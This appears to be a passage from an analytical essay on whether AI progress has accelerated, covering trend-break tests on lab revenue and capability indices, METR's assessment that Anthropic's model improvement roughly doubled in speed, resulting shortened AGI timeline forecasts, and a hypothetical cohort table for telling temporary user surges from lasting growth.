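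The second trend held up well. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to exceed $20 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached about $21 billion. Extending the same line to the end of September 2026 gives $50 billion, which matches OpenAI's reported figure. The stall over the next two months could be a pause or the start of another break, and the test can't distinguish the two without more data.

The two lines in this test have to meet, so it can detect a change in growth but can't represent a jump. The test also assumes that errors are independent. A company's revenue behaves more like a random walk, in which one lucky quarter raises every later figure, so the test can show a break when the cause was only luck.

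### Six months of progress in two

The same problem came up with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 points on this index in February and Mythos Preview about 161. At the old pace of about 15.5 points a year, that 8-point gain would have taken about six months instead of two.

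Anthropic's estimate of how much progress had sped up depended on where it put the break in the trend. With a break at Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With a break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Nearly all the difference between the two estimates comes from a single model. When a new trend contains only two or three data points, a later break makes it steeper because the whole jump is spread over less time.

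Forecasting AI Futures calculated what would happen if growth continued at the pace of the jump. Converting the index into time horizons put Mythos Preview at 87 hours, with the horizon doubling about every month. Seven doublings would bring it to 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The article called this unlikely and said the model was probably an outlier. In November, just over seven months later, METR's update reportedly put the best models at about one work week, less than 1% of the extrapolated figure.

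### Todd's four explanations

Todd considered four explanations that spring, and each implies something different about the models that would come next.

One possible explanation for the jump in Anthropic's scores was chance or catching up. A single score has little effect on the best estimate of a trend, and Anthropic had been behind other companies on the ECI. When outsiders converted Anthropic's scores to the public index, Mythos Preview was roughly on the industry's trend. When a company catches up, its own chart shows a jump but the industry's does not, and the company should then improve at about the same pace as its rivals.

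The jump could also have come from an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large. Training such a model early brings forward progress that would have come later anyway. If this is the explanation, Anthropic's next models should show little improvement until the old trend catches up, and its smaller models should stay on the old trend.

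Todd's third possibility was that AI had begun to learn general skills such as planning and correcting its own mistakes. An AI that can finish tasks of several weeks might then soon manage tasks of several months. In that case, time horizons should grow faster and faster, probably at more than one company. A reader objected that people don't develop this way, because being able to finish a two-week job doesn't make a junior programmer ready to lead a project lasting years.

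Finally, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress sped up. If so, the growth rate should stay higher, and it could keep rising as better models do more of the research. The speedup should also appear in models of every size.

Todd thought the most plausible explanations were chance, catching up and a large training run. Anthropic reported that the gains it could identify came from human research, and said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm this. It said this was the evidence it could least support publicly, because the details were sensitive.

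Claude Opus 4.7, the first follow-up, was announced nine days after Mythos Preview and was back on the old trend, which also suggested that the jump was temporary. But it was a smaller model, and any help researchers got from Mythos Preview would have come too late to affect it much.

### The indicators he named in advance

Todd listed five things to watch over the following three months. Naming them in advance matters because people can interpret almost any later development as support for what they already believe.

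He wanted to see METR's time horizon for Mythos Preview at 80% success. A result of about six hours would confirm that six months of progress had happened in two months. He expected the horizon at 50% success to be about 40 hours, but METR could establish only that it was at least 16 hours, the longest its tasks could measure. If the trend since 2024 had continued from Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon would have been about 19 hours by early April, so a model on the old trend would have reached the limit too.

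Another indicator was whether Anthropic's revenue would stay on its faster trend or slow to OpenAI's pace. It did neither, growing about 6x a year over the next six months. Todd was watching this to see whether AI revenue as a whole was accelerating. By his figures, total AI revenue grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate rose from about $30 billion at the end of 2025 to about $131 billion at the end of October 2026, or 5.9x a year. That is faster than in 2025 but slower than the 8x a year Todd had calculated for early 2026. The two companies count some sales differently, so the comparison is rough.

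A third indicator was the price of computing, which normally falls by about 30% a year but had risen by 30% in four months. This is what we would expect if AI workers were becoming more valuable. Anthropic was still paying high prices for extra capacity in the third quarter. However, any surge in demand could explain the high prices, including one from ordinary programmers using coding agents.

Todd also hoped for better estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in a survey, but he cited Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who estimated that the true gain was about 1.6-fold. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and a problematic framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

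Code output offered a less subjective measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful because AI-written changes tend to be much longer. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

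The remaining indicator, whether the next big models would also be above trend, proved the most useful, but the public could see only some of those models.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

On November 5, METR published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about 15 employees. They also reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

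On Anthropic's index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR therefore put a wider range, 1.3 to 3, around its overall judgment of "around twice".

Unreleased internal models kept improving faster than the old rate, which a single jump with Mythos doesn't explain. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate.

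The data are still compatible with a jump if growth also sped up afterwards, as in dprkay's preferred version. The choice between that version and METR's trend hardly matters for a six-month forecast. If the old rate was 15.5 points a year, dprkay's rate is 1.63 times that, which gives about 12.6 points in six months, while METR's trend of 29 points a year gives 14.5. These forecasts differ by about 2 points, little more than the 1.6 to 1.7 points that separated early and final versions of the same models. Both are far above the 8 points that the old trend implies.

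dprkay also found that Opus models alone had recently gained 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line. This can't last without Opus overtaking the larger models, so it looks like catching up, perhaps because Anthropic could use Mythos to train them. By autumn Opus 5.5 was close to the Mythos line. Smaller models thus took several months to reach the new trend, which is why Opus 4.7 was such poor evidence against it.

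METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This makes it less likely that an unusually large training run explains all of it, although such a run could still explain part of the jump in April. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic's statement that humans were responsible for the advance in Mythos Preview can therefore be true even if AI explains most of the acceleration in October.

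Catching up still explains part of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

Time horizons raise a similar doubt. If progress across the industry had doubled in speed, the doubling time should have fallen by about half. But the doubling time reported from METR's November update was 3.6 months, no shorter than the 89 days (about 2.9 months) METR had found in January for models since 2024. METR changed its tasks between the two estimates, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that general skills were making time horizons grow ever faster.

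### Evidence that outsiders can't see

According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

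Readers can partly check the scores, but they have to trust METR on what caused them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI were redacted. She works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the full report. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. In METR's favour, Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

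Outsiders can test the attribution by working out how productive researchers would have to be. Cotra treats capability as depending on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, any speed-up in overall progress has to come from algorithms. If algorithms normally supply a share s of total progress, they have to improve (1 + s)/s times as fast to double the rate of total progress, which is 3 times as fast if s is a half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds.

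Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally, and the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would therefore have to work 6 to 9 times as fast for algorithms to progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Improvements also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so she guesses that researchers now need a speed-up of about tenfold. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

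The match is surprisingly close, but it depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a speed-up of about fortyfold, roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff then reported. If that estimate is right, even a twelvefold gain falls far short, and something besides AI must explain much of the acceleration. The self-reports also have the same weaknesses as the surveys METR criticised in May.

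Despite these doubts, the acceleration matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

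### A forecast that changed in November

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would arrive before 2029.

Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would automate all white-collar work before 2028. METR's assessment was the biggest reason.

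They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This roughly matches METR's two figures, since 80% of a doubling, counted in multiples, is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation turns METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into 1.2 to 2.4. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%.

A surprise that large can mean that the model or the new measurement is wrong. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' theorem, the report then raises the probability that the speed-up is real from 4% to only 25%. To accept the speed-up as fact, one must either trust METR's measurement much more than that or believe that the initial 4% was far too low. Lifland and colleagues lean toward the second view and discuss several ways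 their model may have failed, without reaching firm conclusions.

They also used simpler methods. One was a simplified version of that model, which extended the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line and gave the second half of 2027. Extending the productivity gains that staff report gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI can handle gave late 2027. These results are fairly close, but they all depend on the recent pace being a lasting trend, and several use data from the same company. If much of the speed-up was catching up, all the dates will be too early.

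The forecasters had some reason to believe the acceleration would last. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, dprkay lists possible limits. Reinforcement learning may already use so much of the training compute that its share can't double again, and the cost of the AI each researcher uses may soon become too high.

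### Following users by starting month

The number of people using a product can also jump. Tracking everyone who joined in the same month, the method used to measure churn, also shows whether the gain is lasting. The gain is temporary if most of the people who joined during the jump later stop using the product.

The table shows a hypothetical AI service that normally attracts 1,000 new users a month. In March, a video about it spreads widely, and 6,000 people join.

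| Joined in | Active in January | February | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 450 | 430 | 420 |
| February | – | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 450 | 430 |
| March | – | – | 6,000 | 1,800 | 900 | 600 |
| April | – | – | – | 1,000 | 600 | 500 |
| May | – | – | – | – | 1,000 | 600 |
| June | – | – | – | – | – | 1,000 |
| All users | 1,000 | 1,600 | 7,100 | 3,750 | 3,380 | 3,550 |

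The bottom row misleadingly suggests that the service took off in March and then collapsed, losing half its users by June. The rows above it show steady growth with a brief disturbance. Without the video, 1,000 people would have joined in March, and 450 of them would still have been active in June. The actual March group still had 600 active users in June, so only 150 of the 5,000 extra people stayed. They raised June's total by about 4%, from 3,400 to 3,550.

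To find out whether the product itself has improved, the analyst compares groups the same number of months after they joined. After two months, 50% of the January group and 50% of the April group were active. If a new feature in March had made the service more useful, a larger share of the later groups should have stayed. Older groups might also have become more active again, which would appear as a rise along a row.

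Small differences between groups can be due to chance. If each group has 1,000 people and about half are still active, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 53% would therefore be weak evidence of a real change, but a rise to 60% would be convincing.

The same table can show each group's spending instead of its number of active users. With both tables, an analyst can see whether growth comes from customers staying or from a shrinking number of customers spending more.

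Forecasters can also compare these groups early enough to inform a six-month forecast. By April, only 30% of the people who had joined in March were still active, compared with 60% of an ordinary group after one month. A forecaster who saw those numbers would have expected most of the surge to disappear and known that the fall in total users did not mean the service was failing.
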